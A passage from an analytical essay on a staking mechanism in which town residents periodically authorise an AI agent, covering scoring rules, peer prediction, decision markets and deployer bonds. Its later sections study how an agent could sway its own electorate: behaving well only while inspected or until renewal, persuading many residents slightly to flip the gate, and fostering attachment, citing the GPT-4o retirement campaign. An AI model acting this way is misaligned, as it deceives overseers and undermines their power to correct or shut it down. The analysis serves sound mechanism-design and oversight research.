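Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, discuss the same problem for prediction markets in which AI agents trade. They recommend specifying in advance what counts as an outcome and which sources are admissible, and keeping adjudicators separate from traders. They also simulated a market with a monitor that gathers evidence. When the sponsor paid for each report instead of for new evidence, the monitor filed the same evidence repeatedly, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world, out of up to 60. A town that paid its inspectors per incident report might get a similar result.

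### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Residents also need some idea of what the agent will do next, so the 2026 model pays people for honest forecasts. If a credible verdict will arrive later, the operator can use a scoring rule, which bases the payment on the forecast and what then happens. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected payment is higher when she reports her honest belief than when she reports anything else.

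The quadratic rule is an example. A person who puts the probability of an event at y receives:

- 2y − y² if it happens
- 1 − y² if it doesn't

Suppose Dana, the owner of the delivery firm, thinks there is a 30% chance of a harm finding. Her expected score is 0.79 if she reports 0.3, but 0.70 if she reports 0 to help the agent. In general, someone who believes p and reports y lowers their expected score by (p − y)², so small lies reduce it slightly and large ones reduce it much more.

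The rule rewards forecasts of the auditors' verdict, which may differ from whether harm occurred. If Dana thinks there is a 30% chance of harm and expects auditors to miss half of harmful cases, she does best to report 15%.

### The truth serum

When no verdict is available, Chandra and colleagues use the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores people's reports against one another. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) introduced the method, which is designed for groups of three or more. Each person answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent disrupt your month?", and predicts what share of the others will say yes.

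The operator scores Asha's prediction against Cleo's answer with a quadratic rule. To score Asha's yes or no, the operator takes Bram's prediction, y, and raises it if she said yes or lowers it if she said no. The change is the smaller of y and 1 − y. The operator then scores the adjusted number as if it were a second prediction of Cleo's answer.

Suppose Bram predicted 0.4, and write p for the probability, in Asha's view, that Cleo will say yes.

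| Asha's answer | Adjusted prediction | Score if Cleo says yes | Score if Cleo says no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0.6p |
| No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

The expected scores are equal when p is 0.4, so saying yes gives Asha the higher expected score exactly when she thinks the probability that Cleo will say yes is above 0.4. Whatever Bram predicts, that prediction is the threshold, because the quadratic rule gives Asha a higher expected score the closer the adjusted number is to her own belief, and Bram's prediction is always halfway between the two adjusted numbers she can choose.

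This makes honesty the best policy only if people start from the same beliefs, though the operator doesn't need to know what those beliefs are. In Witkowski and Parkes' example, applied to the town, everyone thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent had a bad month, in which 80% of residents notice disruption, and a 30% chance that it had a good one, in which 10% do. If Bram noticed nothing, he predicts a 34% chance of a yes from Cleo. Knowing that Bram noticed nothing, Asha would put that chance at 66% if she had noticed disruption herself and at 17% if she hadn't. Bram's 34% lies between the two, so Asha does best by answering honestly in either case. The same is true if Bram noticed disruption.

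But the penalty for lying is small. If Asha noticed disruption and denies it, she loses about 0.13 points on average. Each resident can score at most 2 points, so a town with 1,000 residents and a budget of 100 units can guarantee only 0.05 units per point. Lying would therefore cost her about 0.006 units, while another month of the agent is worth 10 units to her. The gate doesn't count these reports, but other residents may rely on them when they stake.

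Another difficulty is that people in the 2026 model can see all earlier reports. If Asha knew Cleo's answer, she would score best by copying it. To prevent this, Witkowski and Parkes propose collecting reports in groups of three and publishing them only after scoring the group.

Real disruption also comes in degrees, from a flicker to a day without power. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses people who must report yes or no but know more than that answer can convey. In equilibrium, they say yes when the disruption they observe is above some cut-off. That cut-off depends on how they expect others to report, and it need not match the town's definition of harm.

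### Errors that everyone shares

The truth serum never checks a report against what happened. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains that honest reports should agree closely because people's observations have a common cause. That cause is usually what they are reporting on, but it could also be a misleading status page that everybody has read.

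Suppose every resident believes such a page, reports no disruption and predicts that nobody else will report any. Each gets the maximum score of 2, just as they would if the agent had behaved perfectly. If one resident discovers the truth, she cannot raise her score by reporting it.

An error can cause problems even if not everyone makes it. The cold-store owner knows that the agent harmed her and that few others noticed. Suppose she expects a 10% chance that a randomly chosen resident will report harm, while her reference has predicted 20%. Her expected score is 0.82 for an honest yes and 0.90 for a false no. The proof that honesty scores best doesn't apply to her because she doesn't share her neighbours' starting beliefs. The method is therefore weak at finding harm that falls on a few people, which the gate also tends to discount.

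Witkowski and Parkes acknowledge that without some trusted reports, peer prediction always has several equilibria. They describe a version in which no other equilibrium gives people higher scores than the honest one. This removes a reason to agree on a false answer but does not help people who are sincerely mistaken. A town could audit a random sample of reports, but it would then need the human verifier that the method was supposed to replace.

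### Forecasts about an agent that never runs

In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each available option so that a decision maker can choose the best. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea, and government by such markets is called futarchy. The 2026 model includes an optional market in which traders forecast how the agent will behave. The gate does not use the forecast, but residents can read it before they stake.

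A well-known weakness of such forecasts is that they can give forecasters a reason to mislead the decision-maker. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who has to hire one of two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second 80%. An expert agrees about the second but thinks the first has a 70% chance. She can profit only by correcting the first forecast, and only if the manager hires that developer. She therefore has a reason to push the second developer's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires the first.

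For an agent, the same problem discourages warnings. Suppose the market forecast is a 10% chance of verified harm, Dana has good reason to think the chance is 50%, and residents will refuse the agent if the forecast goes above 25%. The market pays her the improvement in quadratic score over the previous forecast. Moving the forecast to 50% would earn her 0.16 on average if the agent ran, but residents would refuse it, so nobody would learn whether she was right and she would earn nothing. If she stops at 24%, the agent runs and she expects to earn about 0.09, so she does best by understating the danger just enough to keep the agent running.

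Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that honest forecasting requires the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. The market must then divide each score by the chosen option's probability. If the town ran a refused agent 5% of the time, it would multiply Dana's score by 20 in those cases. Her expected payment for an honest warning would return to 0.16, and she would have no reason to misreport her forecast.

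But the agent would then run in about one in twenty of the months when residents had refused it, and the cold-store owner would bear the losses. This defeats much of the purpose of a refusal. Chen, Kash and colleagues themselves doubt that a manager would credibly promise to hire the slower developer occasionally.

Making the random runs rarer raises the financial risk. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities bring highly variable rewards and large possible losses for the sponsor. With a 5% chance of a random run, Dana would receive 11.2 if the refused agent ran and did harm, and would owe 4.8 if it ran and did none. With a 1% chance, these amounts would be 56 and 24.

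The town could instead ask everyone to forecast at the same time, without seeing other forecasts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a fixed decision rule can then elicit honest forecasts, because nobody can be sure what the group will decide. Using this method in the 2026 model would mean keeping forecasts private during the window, and it would not help if everyone already expected a refusal.

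Even honest forecasts can mislead because, as the blog post *Decision Selection Bias* points out, a decision market estimates what will happen given a decision, not what the decision will cause. Suppose the chance of harm is 5% in mild months and 50% in hot ones, and traders forecast before anyone knows the weather. If residents will authorise the agent only in mild months, traders will correctly forecast a 5% chance of harm given authorisation. A resident who relied on that figure in a hot month would underestimate the risk tenfold. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this problem dooms decision markets altogether, but that seems too strong for a scheme in which residents can weigh a forecast against other evidence.

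### Markets that made real decisions

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used the randomisation remedy in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They asked 162 social scientists to trade on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. They then repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the other 17. They scaled traders' payoffs by the inverse of each study's chance of selection.

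Ten of the 12 high-priced studies replicated, against 4 of the 12 low-priced ones. The researchers call this suggestive evidence because the difference between the groups (p = 0.036) did not meet their strict significance threshold of 0.005. The result shows that a market with the right incentives can work, but the conditions were favourable. A clear statistical test determined each outcome, and repeating two extra experiments harmed nobody.

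In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism held a contest that more closely resembled government. A decision market and the network's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same 22 to receive grants. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, deposits in the market's picks grew by about $32.5 million more over 84 days than deposits in the council's picks. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth. The market also chose the worst-performing project.

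The market predicted growth of $239 million for its five picks, which was roughly $200 million too high. Optimism suggests several reasons, including that traders used play money and that projects had an incentive to inflate forecasts in order to win grants. A market can still pick the best five of 22 projects when all its forecasts are too high, but a town with a single agent has nothing to rank and needs to know how likely harm is. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters.

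Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* separately examines whether the grants caused the growth by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off, which had almost the same forecasts. The town couldn't make this comparison because it has no near-identical agent that it narrowly refused.

A market for a single town might also attract few traders. *where are all the decision markets* lists unfamiliarity with conditional bets as one reason decision markets remain rare. The town market's price may also be misleading. One expert quoted by Ahart (2026), in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, warns that a price on a scientific risk may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of the contract, and is best used as one signal among many.

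Markets still require trusted people. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to get a market to value a harmful proposal highly, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals. Those reviewers can approve their own bad proposals and block better ones.

### The deployer's bond and the liability cap

Chandra and colleagues make the deployer post a bond before each period, and offer it limited liability in return. Its payoff is

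D(π − ΛH) − L(1 − E) − k

As before, D is 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. π is what the deployer earns from running the agent for a period, and Λ is the bond. H is 1 if a finding of harm survives challenge. L is the liability the deployer faces outside the scheme, E is 1 if the agent stayed within its authorised limits, and k is the cost of posting the bond. If the agent stays within its authorised limits, the deployer can lose no more than the bond, however much harm the agent does.

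Suppose the deployer earns 50 from a month of running, the bond is 60, posting it costs 2, and the chance of a harm finding is 10%. If residents authorise the agent 70% of the time, joining the scheme is worth

0.7 × (50 − 0.1 × 60) − 2 = 28.8

The formula assumes an agent earns nothing without authorisation, so it doesn't cover a deployer that runs its agent outside the scheme. Such a deployer would earn 50 every month but risk being sued. If it faced a 10% chance of paying 400, it would expect to earn 50 − 40 = 10 and would do better to join. If the payment were only 150, it would expect to earn 35 and would stay out. The two options are equally good at a payment of 212, or twice that if courts caught only half the cases. Chandra and colleagues accept that the cap attracts nobody unless liability outside the scheme is severe.

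The cap also weakens the deployer's incentive to take care. Suppose a monthly inspection costing 10 would cut the chance of a 200-unit loss from 10% to 2%. The inspection would save residents 16 on average, but with a bond of 60 it would save the deployer only 4.8, so the deployer would skip it. A bond above 125 would make the inspection worthwhile for the deployer. At that level, joining would still be worth about 24 a month if the cost of posting the bond didn't rise, so the town has some room to ask for a larger bond.

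Chandra and colleagues also treat a large bond as a sign that the deployer trusts its agent, but how reliable that sign is depends on the verifier. A deployer with a 30% chance of owing a bond of 60 loses 18 on average if auditors catch every case, but only 1.8 if they catch one in ten.

Another problem is that any surviving finding costs the deployer its whole bond, which goes to the objectors whom the agent harmed. If the cold-store owner is the only objector harmed, she receives 60 for a loss of 36. With a token stake, she ends up about 24 ahead, so she would rather the agent ran if she thinks a finding is more than 60% likely. The proof that objectors always want a halt leaves out this compensation. The town could fix this by taking only the assessed loss from the bond.

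### A stake as the price of compensation

Since objectors need a stake to claim compensation, however small, many residents might make token ones. If a hundred of them stake 0.01 each and nobody else objects, their effective support is

(100 × √0.01)² = 10² = 100

That cancels the support of the five residents who staked 4 each. Net support is zero, and the agent stops or stays off.

This is arguably a fair count of the people at risk. The agent exposes a hundred people to power cuts they didn't choose, and the gate is meant to give weight to the number of people on each side. A hundred supporters staking 0.01 each would have the same weight on the other side. Anyone who accepts that five residents can outvote the cold-store owner because there are more of them has little reason to object when a hundred residents match the five.

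But people may stake against an agent without opposing it. Suppose each of the hundred gains 0.10 a month from better roads and has a 5% chance of losing 1 in a power cut. On average, each is 0.05 better off with the agent. Each also has a reason to stake 0.01 against it, because the stake buys a claim worth about 0.05 and seems unlikely to change the result by itself. If they all do this, their combined stakes stop an agent that all of them want.

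People who stake to insure themselves therefore distort the count. A simple test is whether they would still stake if compensation didn't depend on it. People who oppose a halt have no similar reason to make a token stake, so the distortion always favours a halt.

The rule also leaves out people with good claims. Asha, who supports the agent, gets nothing if one of its lorries wrecks her car. A newcomer who didn't know about the scheme also gets nothing, as does anyone hurt in a way that nobody foresaw. If the agent harms only such people, the model has no rule for who should receive the bond.

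The town could instead compensate everyone with a verified loss, whether or not they had staked. Supporters would then have no reason to stake against the agent just to qualify for compensation. But verifiers would face more claims, and objectors would have less reason to stake, since they already forfeit their stakes whenever the agent runs. The town could keep a count of those at risk by letting residents register for free and publishing the number alongside the stakes.

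## What it means for an agent to influence its own electorate

The calculations so far have taken residents' valuations as given, but the agent can change them. In the 2026 model it holds no governance currency and cannot stake, though it deals with residents every day. Suppose it answers their reports of icy roads and mentions in each reply how many lorries it has sent out. People who had never thought about the agent may come to value it slightly, and some of them will stake.

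In Chandra and colleagues' model, each stakeholder has a private belief about whether the agent will behave acceptably, based on the record of earlier periods, the size of the bond, published evaluations, audits, insurance prices and other people's stakes. The record is one of the strongest of these signals, and the agent's own conduct produces it. An agent could therefore behave well just to win renewal. It could also persuade people directly or create a false appearance of public support. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem of their design.

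### A definition of robustness

Write θ for the list of residents' valuations without the agent's influence, and θ̃ for their induced valuations, the ones they hold after it. Chandra and colleagues call a mechanism δ-robust if, for every manipulation that satisfies

‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ δ

the equilibrium decision is the same as it would have been under θ. The double bars stand for a measure of the distance between the two lists, and δ is the largest shift the mechanism must withstand. This is a target, and they don't prove that any mechanism meets it.

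No useful gate can literally meet this requirement if the agent can shift valuations in any direction. The gate responds only to stakes, which depend on induced valuations. If net support is just below the start margin, a tiny shift can change the gate's decision. A rule whose decisions no small shift could change would have to authorise every agent or none, because a chain of small shifts connects any set of valuations to any other.

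Robustness can still describe a particular town in a particular month, as the distance between residents' valuations and the nearest point at which the decision changes. To calculate it, the town would need to choose a distance measure, since the definition doesn't specify one, and know what residents' valuations would be without the agent's influence.

### Whether the problem is new

An AI agent can shape the electorate that funds it. Chandra and colleagues write that this problem has no analogue in the public-goods literature, which is a fair description of the crowdfunding models they build on, where a project such as a park cannot try to persuade its contributors. The claim is too strong for economics and politics more widely. Contractors lobby councils to renew their contracts, and economists have long studied advertising that changes what people want.

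Public programmes can also create their own supporters. *Bringing the Constituents Back In*, a history based on Americans' letters to Congress, examines the expansion of Social Security pensions in the 1950s and finds that amending the programme both resulted from and helped create groups who felt entitled to make claims on the government. But Galvin and Thurston (2018) argue in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* that policies often fail to generate political support for themselves.

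*Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (2017) considers an attacker who tries to manipulate an election by spreading messages through a social network. It gives algorithms that come close to the largest possible change in the margin of victory, though maximising the attacker's chance of winning is hard in narrow races. *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences* (2019) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker knew every voter's preferences. In the 2026 scheme, contributions are public, so an agent could see who had staked how much on which side.

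Unlike lobbyists and advertisers, agents may influence people without anyone planning it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

Researchers tested when such incentives affect behaviour. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between an action that gave a larger reward immediately and one that gave a smaller reward now but a larger one at the next step. Learners trained only on immediate reward almost always chose the first action, as intended. The researchers then added an outer procedure that regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often switched to the second action, although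 the rewards had not changed. In a simulated news service, the outer procedure also made users' interests change faster and further.

Recurring authorisation could favour agents that influence their electorate. Suppose a deployer runs different versions of an agent in fifty towns and replaces those that lose authorisation with copies of those that keep it. Versions that raise residents' valuations will spread, whether they do better work or flatter people more. This can happen without the deployer knowing which trait it is selecting for.

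### Which valuation is the true one

Much of an agent's influence is proper. A resident who expected little from it may reasonably value it more after it keeps the roads gritted all winter. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes in people's preferences that result from good arguments or evidence. They distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and usually prefer the first.

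*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of evaluating outcomes can change in response to an AI system's actions. In this model, the system influences her if her evaluations develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. By this definition, an agent that grits roads influences everyone who learns to value the gritting, so finding influence doesn't show that anything is wrong.

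In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time, the gains from converting him outweigh the initial loss within three steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The size of a shift therefore can't show whether it is legitimate, which is a problem for any definition of robustness based only on distance.

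Suppose a resident of the town guessed, before she had any contact with the agent, that a period of running would be worth 1 to her. She now values it at 4. There are several possible reasons:

- **Honest agent:** it grits her road reliably, and the service really is worth 4 to her.
- **Watched agent:** it works well only when inspectors are checking. Over the whole period it leaves her worse off by 1, through power cuts she hasn't traced to it.
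- **Companionable agent:** its practical service is worth 1 to her, but she has grown attached to its daily messages and would miss them.

The table shows what three possible standards would give as her true valuation.

| Standard | Honest agent | Watched agent | Companionable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her valuation before contact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her valuation under full information | 4 | −1 | Unclear |
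| Her valuation without deceptive influence | 4 | −1 or 1 | 4, if it never misled her |

Using residents' valuations from before contact with the agent stops it from gaining by flattery, but also ignores everything they learn afterwards. It undervalues the honest agent and overvalues the watched one. Carroll and colleagues show that relying on initial preferences can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown, and can even make them miserable. In another of their examples, Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate being one.

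A full-information test gives the right answer for both the honest and the watched agent. But to apply it, the town would have to know how the agent behaves when nobody is checking, and the watched agent conceals this. The test also can't settle the case of the companionable agent, because the resident might learn exactly how its messages came to matter to her and still value them at 4.

A ban on deceptive influence is easier to enforce, since auditors can look for false statements and staged behaviour. But it doesn't always determine which valuation to use. Without the deception, the resident might have seen the watched agent's bad behaviour and valued it at −1, or she might have known nothing and kept her guess of 1. The ban also allows her attachment to the companionable agent, as long as nothing the agent told her was false.

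### Misleading people with the truth

A ban on deception would also allow selective but accurate evidence. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a proposal to pass and can choose what a pilot test will reveal. In one example, the proposal would give one of three voters 1.1 and take 1 from each of the other two. All three are equally likely to be the winner, so each expects to lose 0.3 and would vote no.

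The politician designs a test that reveals only the name of one loser. Each of the other two voters then has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so both vote yes. The proposal always passes and leaves each voter 0.3 worse off on average than if it had failed, even though the test is accurate and everyone draws the correct conclusion from it.

Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority rule, this kind of influence never makes a majority better off. A higher threshold can help by forcing the politician to run a more informative test. In the example, no test could win unanimous approval, because the three voters' losses always exceed their gains.

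The gate would reject this proposal because it accounts for how much people stake. If the voters staked their expected gains and losses and there were no margin or minimum support, the two supporters would have an effective support of (2√0.05)² = 0.2 against the loser's 1. But the same trick would work if the winner stood to gain 1.9. Each supporter would expect to gain 0.45, giving them 1.8 against 1, although total losses would still exceed total gains. If the test had identified the winner, the two losers would have defeated the proposal by 4 to 1.9. A deployer that chooses what the monthly report measures may have the same power as the politician.

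### Avoiding the choice, or choosing a baseline

Economists have faced a similar difficulty with advertising, since whether it makes people better off can depend on whether it is judged by their tastes before or after they see it. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, argued that the market produces too much taste-changing advertising even by the tastes it creates, which would remove the need to choose between the two standards. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, replied that their analysis fails with more than one consumer because it assumes that goods already go to the people who would want them most after the advertising, and so leaves out the benefit of redirecting goods to those people.

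Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals tries to avoid choosing among the different versions of a person that the system could bring about. It permits only behaviour that every version would rate at least as highly as inaction. They concede that often only inaction will qualify.

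A town could adapt this by authorising an agent only if it passes the gate under both the old and the new valuations. Suppose five residents each valued the honest agent at 1 before contact and 4 afterwards, while the cold-store owner would lose 36. The supporters' score would be 100 under the new valuations but only 25 under the old ones, which is below the owner's 36, so the agent would have to stop even though the residents had found it useful. Such caution is less strange in oversight, where refusal is a normal outcome, than it would be for a personal assistant, but it would still deprive residents of a service they had good reason to want.

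In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence people, but they try to limit how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a chosen baseline. The distance between them must stay below a cap at every step, and the total over time must stay within a budget. They leave the measure of distance, the baseline and both limits open.

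The baseline could be a person doing the agent's job rather than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor for a teaching system, and a town could similarly ask how residents would value the same results if human staff had produced them. That would give about 4 for the honest agent, −1 for the watched one and 1 for the companionable one, plus any fondness residents would have developed for a friendly dispatcher. This seems the most sensible baseline considered here because it lets people learn from results without counting their attachment to the agent. But nobody can observe these valuations directly, and estimating them would still require evidence of what the watched agent had concealed.

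Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not increase people's expected factual errors. This requirement would rule out the watched agent's deception but not the politician's pilot test, which leaves voters better informed.

### How little influence it takes

Even if a town settled on a baseline, the gate could be very sensitive to departures from it. Suppose the agent is off, there is no start margin, the five supporters stake 4 each, and the cold-store owner stakes 144. The supporters' square roots sum to 10 and the owner's is 12, so the agent trails 100 to 144 when these are squared. If the agent raises its supporters' sum of roots by 2, it draws level, which is enough to start.

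Now suppose the agent raises the valuations of m indifferent residents by a total of d, spread evenly, and they stake what the period has become worth to them. Each contributes d/m, so together they add

m × √(d/m) = √(md)

to the sum of roots. The decision changes once md reaches 4. The table compares this with influencing people who already have a firm view.

| Whose valuations change | Shift per person | Total shift needed |
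|---|---|---|
| The cold-store owner | 44 | 44 |
| One existing supporter | 12 | 12 |
| All five supporters | 1.76 | 8.8 |
| One indifferent resident | 4 | 4 |
| Ten indifferent residents | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| A hundred indifferent residents | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The agent therefore needs the smallest total shift in stakes when it persuades many residents slightly, because square roots give small stakes disproportionate weight. Sybil attacks exploit the same property, but identity checks cannot help here because every new supporter is a real person. If the gate added up stakes instead, the agent would need a total shift of 124, however it was spread. A headcount would be even more vulnerable than the gate, since any shift above zero would win an indifferent resident's full vote.

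### Minimum stakes and wider margins

Hardly anyone would bother to stake 0.0004, so the effort of taking part already offers some protection. A formal minimum stake would add to it. With a minimum of 1, the agent would have to raise an indifferent resident's valuation by 1 before she could stake without risking more than the period was worth to her. Shifting two such residents, by a total of 2, would be enough to change the decision.

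But a minimum stake makes residents just below it easy targets. If two people already value the agent at 0.99, raising each valuation by 0.01, a total shift of only 0.02, brings them in with a full unit each. A minimum also excludes people with small losses. Without one, a hundred residents who would each lose 0.5 could have an effective support of 5,000, but none would stake 1 to avoid that loss.

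With a wider margin, an agent must shift support more, whatever kind of persuasion it uses. With a start margin of 50, the agent needs an effective support of 194, so it must add about 3.9 to the sum of roots instead of 2. The total shift needed rises from 0.4 to about 1.5 across ten people, and from 0.04 to about 0.15 across a hundred. An agent could cancel this increase by reaching about four times as many people. The margin would also make it harder for an honest agent to start, because the gate cannot distinguish earned support from induced support.

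### How to measure the shift

The choice of measure affects what a promise of δ-robustness means. With no margin, the smallest evenly spread shift that changes the decision is:

| Measure of the shift | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual shifts | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Euclidean distance (square root of the sum of squares) | 4 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Largest individual shift | 4 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
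| Number of people affected | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a town wants protection against shifts of up to 0.1. If it measures influence by the sum of individual shifts, the guarantee does not cover influencing ten people, because their shifts total 0.4. If it measures influence by the largest individual shift, the guarantee does cover this case, and the gate fails. A cap on how much the agent may change any one person, such as the one Kanwal and Tran propose, would therefore do little to protect the decision unless it were extremely tight.

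Only the last measure makes broad persuasion look difficult, and it would be the relevant one if contacting people took most of the effort. Suppose reaching each resident takes c units of effort. Influencing m people then takes cm + 4/m in total, which is lowest when m is 2/√c. The agent does best to approach two people if c is 1, and twenty if c is 0.01. An agent that already answers everybody's messages about icy roads needs almost no extra effort to reach one more person, so its easiest strategy is to influence the whole town very slightly.

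## How agents can move their electorates, and what defences exist

An agent that already talks to most of the town could shift support in several ways, which enter the 2026 model at different points.

| Channel | What changes first | How the change reaches the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A good record | Residents' belief that the agent will behave acceptably | They value the next period more, and stake more |
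| Direct persuasion | Valuations, or supporters' willingness to take part | Larger stakes, or more of them |
| Attachment | Valuations of people who use the agent often | Larger stakes, and resistance to a halt |
| Simulated support | Residents' impression of what their neighbours think | Real residents follow the apparent majority |

### Earning trust before it matters

In Chandra and colleagues' model, a resident thinks the agent will behave acceptably with probability ½ + ε, where ε lies between 0 and ½. This excludes anyone who expects the agent to misbehave, which is odd for a scheme meant to register distrust. A good record raises ε. But ε doesn't appear in the payoff formula or in Theorem 5.7, so it can affect the decision only by changing how much people value a period in which the agent runs. Chandra and colleagues say it does this but don't specify how.

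Dana, the owner of the delivery firm, gains 10 in a good month and loses 10 in a bad one. If she puts the chance of a good month at p, she values the next period at 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At first p is one half, so she stakes nothing. Suppose she then sees twelve good months and updates p by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate that puts the chance of another good month after n in a row at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Her p rises to 13/14, or about 93%, and her valuation rises to about 8.6.

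The rule assumes that the same process produces the agent's behaviour every month. Suppose Dana instead thinks the agent is equally likely to be reliable or to be waiting for a month in which misbehaving would benefit it. Either kind of agent would have behaved well for all twelve months, so she should still think the two equally likely.

An agent that behaves well to win renewal still benefits residents for those twelve months. The incentive lasts as long as future periods are worth more to the agent or its deployer than anything it could gain by misbehaving once. But more support also brings a larger compute budget, up to the safety ceiling, so the damage an agent can do increases with residents' trust in it.

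Direct evidence on this channel is scarce. The other three have more.

### Persuading residents

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Across 76,977 responses and 707 issues, the researchers compared participants' opinions on a 100-point scale with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model moved opinion by almost 12 points in conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes.

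Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message, which implies the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. The town's agent, which adds a line about its lorries to each reply, would probably have a smaller effect than either. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point, so an agent wouldn't need to know much about residents to persuade them. Filling the conversation with facts worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

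Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. People who read many false claims were hardly more likely to feel they had been lied to (correlation 0.05). Residents who learn about an agent's record from the agent itself would probably miss its errors too.

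The same researchers also ran an experiment that comes closer to staking. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let each person donate some or all of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI beforehand raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more on average. Both effects would increase support at the gate, since m people who stake c each have an effective support of m²c. But the donors were giving away money they had only just received, which is easier than staking currency they might need next month.

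An agent can also change the decision without changing anyone's valuation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults in total, in which AI models encouraged people to support real petitions. Compared with a neutral conversation, this encouragement raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, although it changed attitudes mainly among those who didn't.

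In the earlier turnout example, 50 of 1,000 supporters staked 1 unit each, for an effective support of 2,500. If the agent raised participation by 12.8 points, 178 people would stake and effective support would be 31,684, more than twelve times as much. This would not count as influence under δ-robustness, which measures only shifts in valuations, because all 1,000 would value the agent as before. Higher turnout is usually welcome, but here only the agent's supporters would have an assistant reminding them to take part.

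These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast for the town, because the researchers paid people to hold the conversations and told the models to persuade them, and signing a petition is a smaller commitment than putting up a stake. Getting residents to listen for ten minutes may be harder than persuading them once they do.

### Attachment and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

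In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers coded all 1,482 English-language posts they had collected from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said no other model was an adequate replacement. A post could give two reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, to classify the posts.

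In the 2026 model, attachment raises a user's valuation and widens the gap between keeping this agent and accepting another that does the same work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), written soon after the switch, considers why developers may maintain such systems longer than is technically optimal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement.

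Neither set of posts shows how common such attachment was. Lai's came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who post under a campaign's hashtag are unlikely to be typical users. Yet the gate would give even the smaller group great weight. If 381 verified people staked 1 unit each, their effective support would be 381² = 145,161, and a lone objector would have to stake 145,161 units to match them.

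OpenAI had the final say and went ahead with retiring GPT-4o in February, when the number of posts was at its highest. The gate would have prevented an operator bound by it from doing this. Whether the gate would have been wrong to block the retirement depends on which valuation should count, the same question raised by the example of the companionable agent. These users mostly knew what GPT-4o was and still wanted it.

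The campaign isn't evidence that GPT-4o tried to make people defend it. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, which suggests that training can make a model ingratiating even when the developer doesn't want that.

### Simulated support

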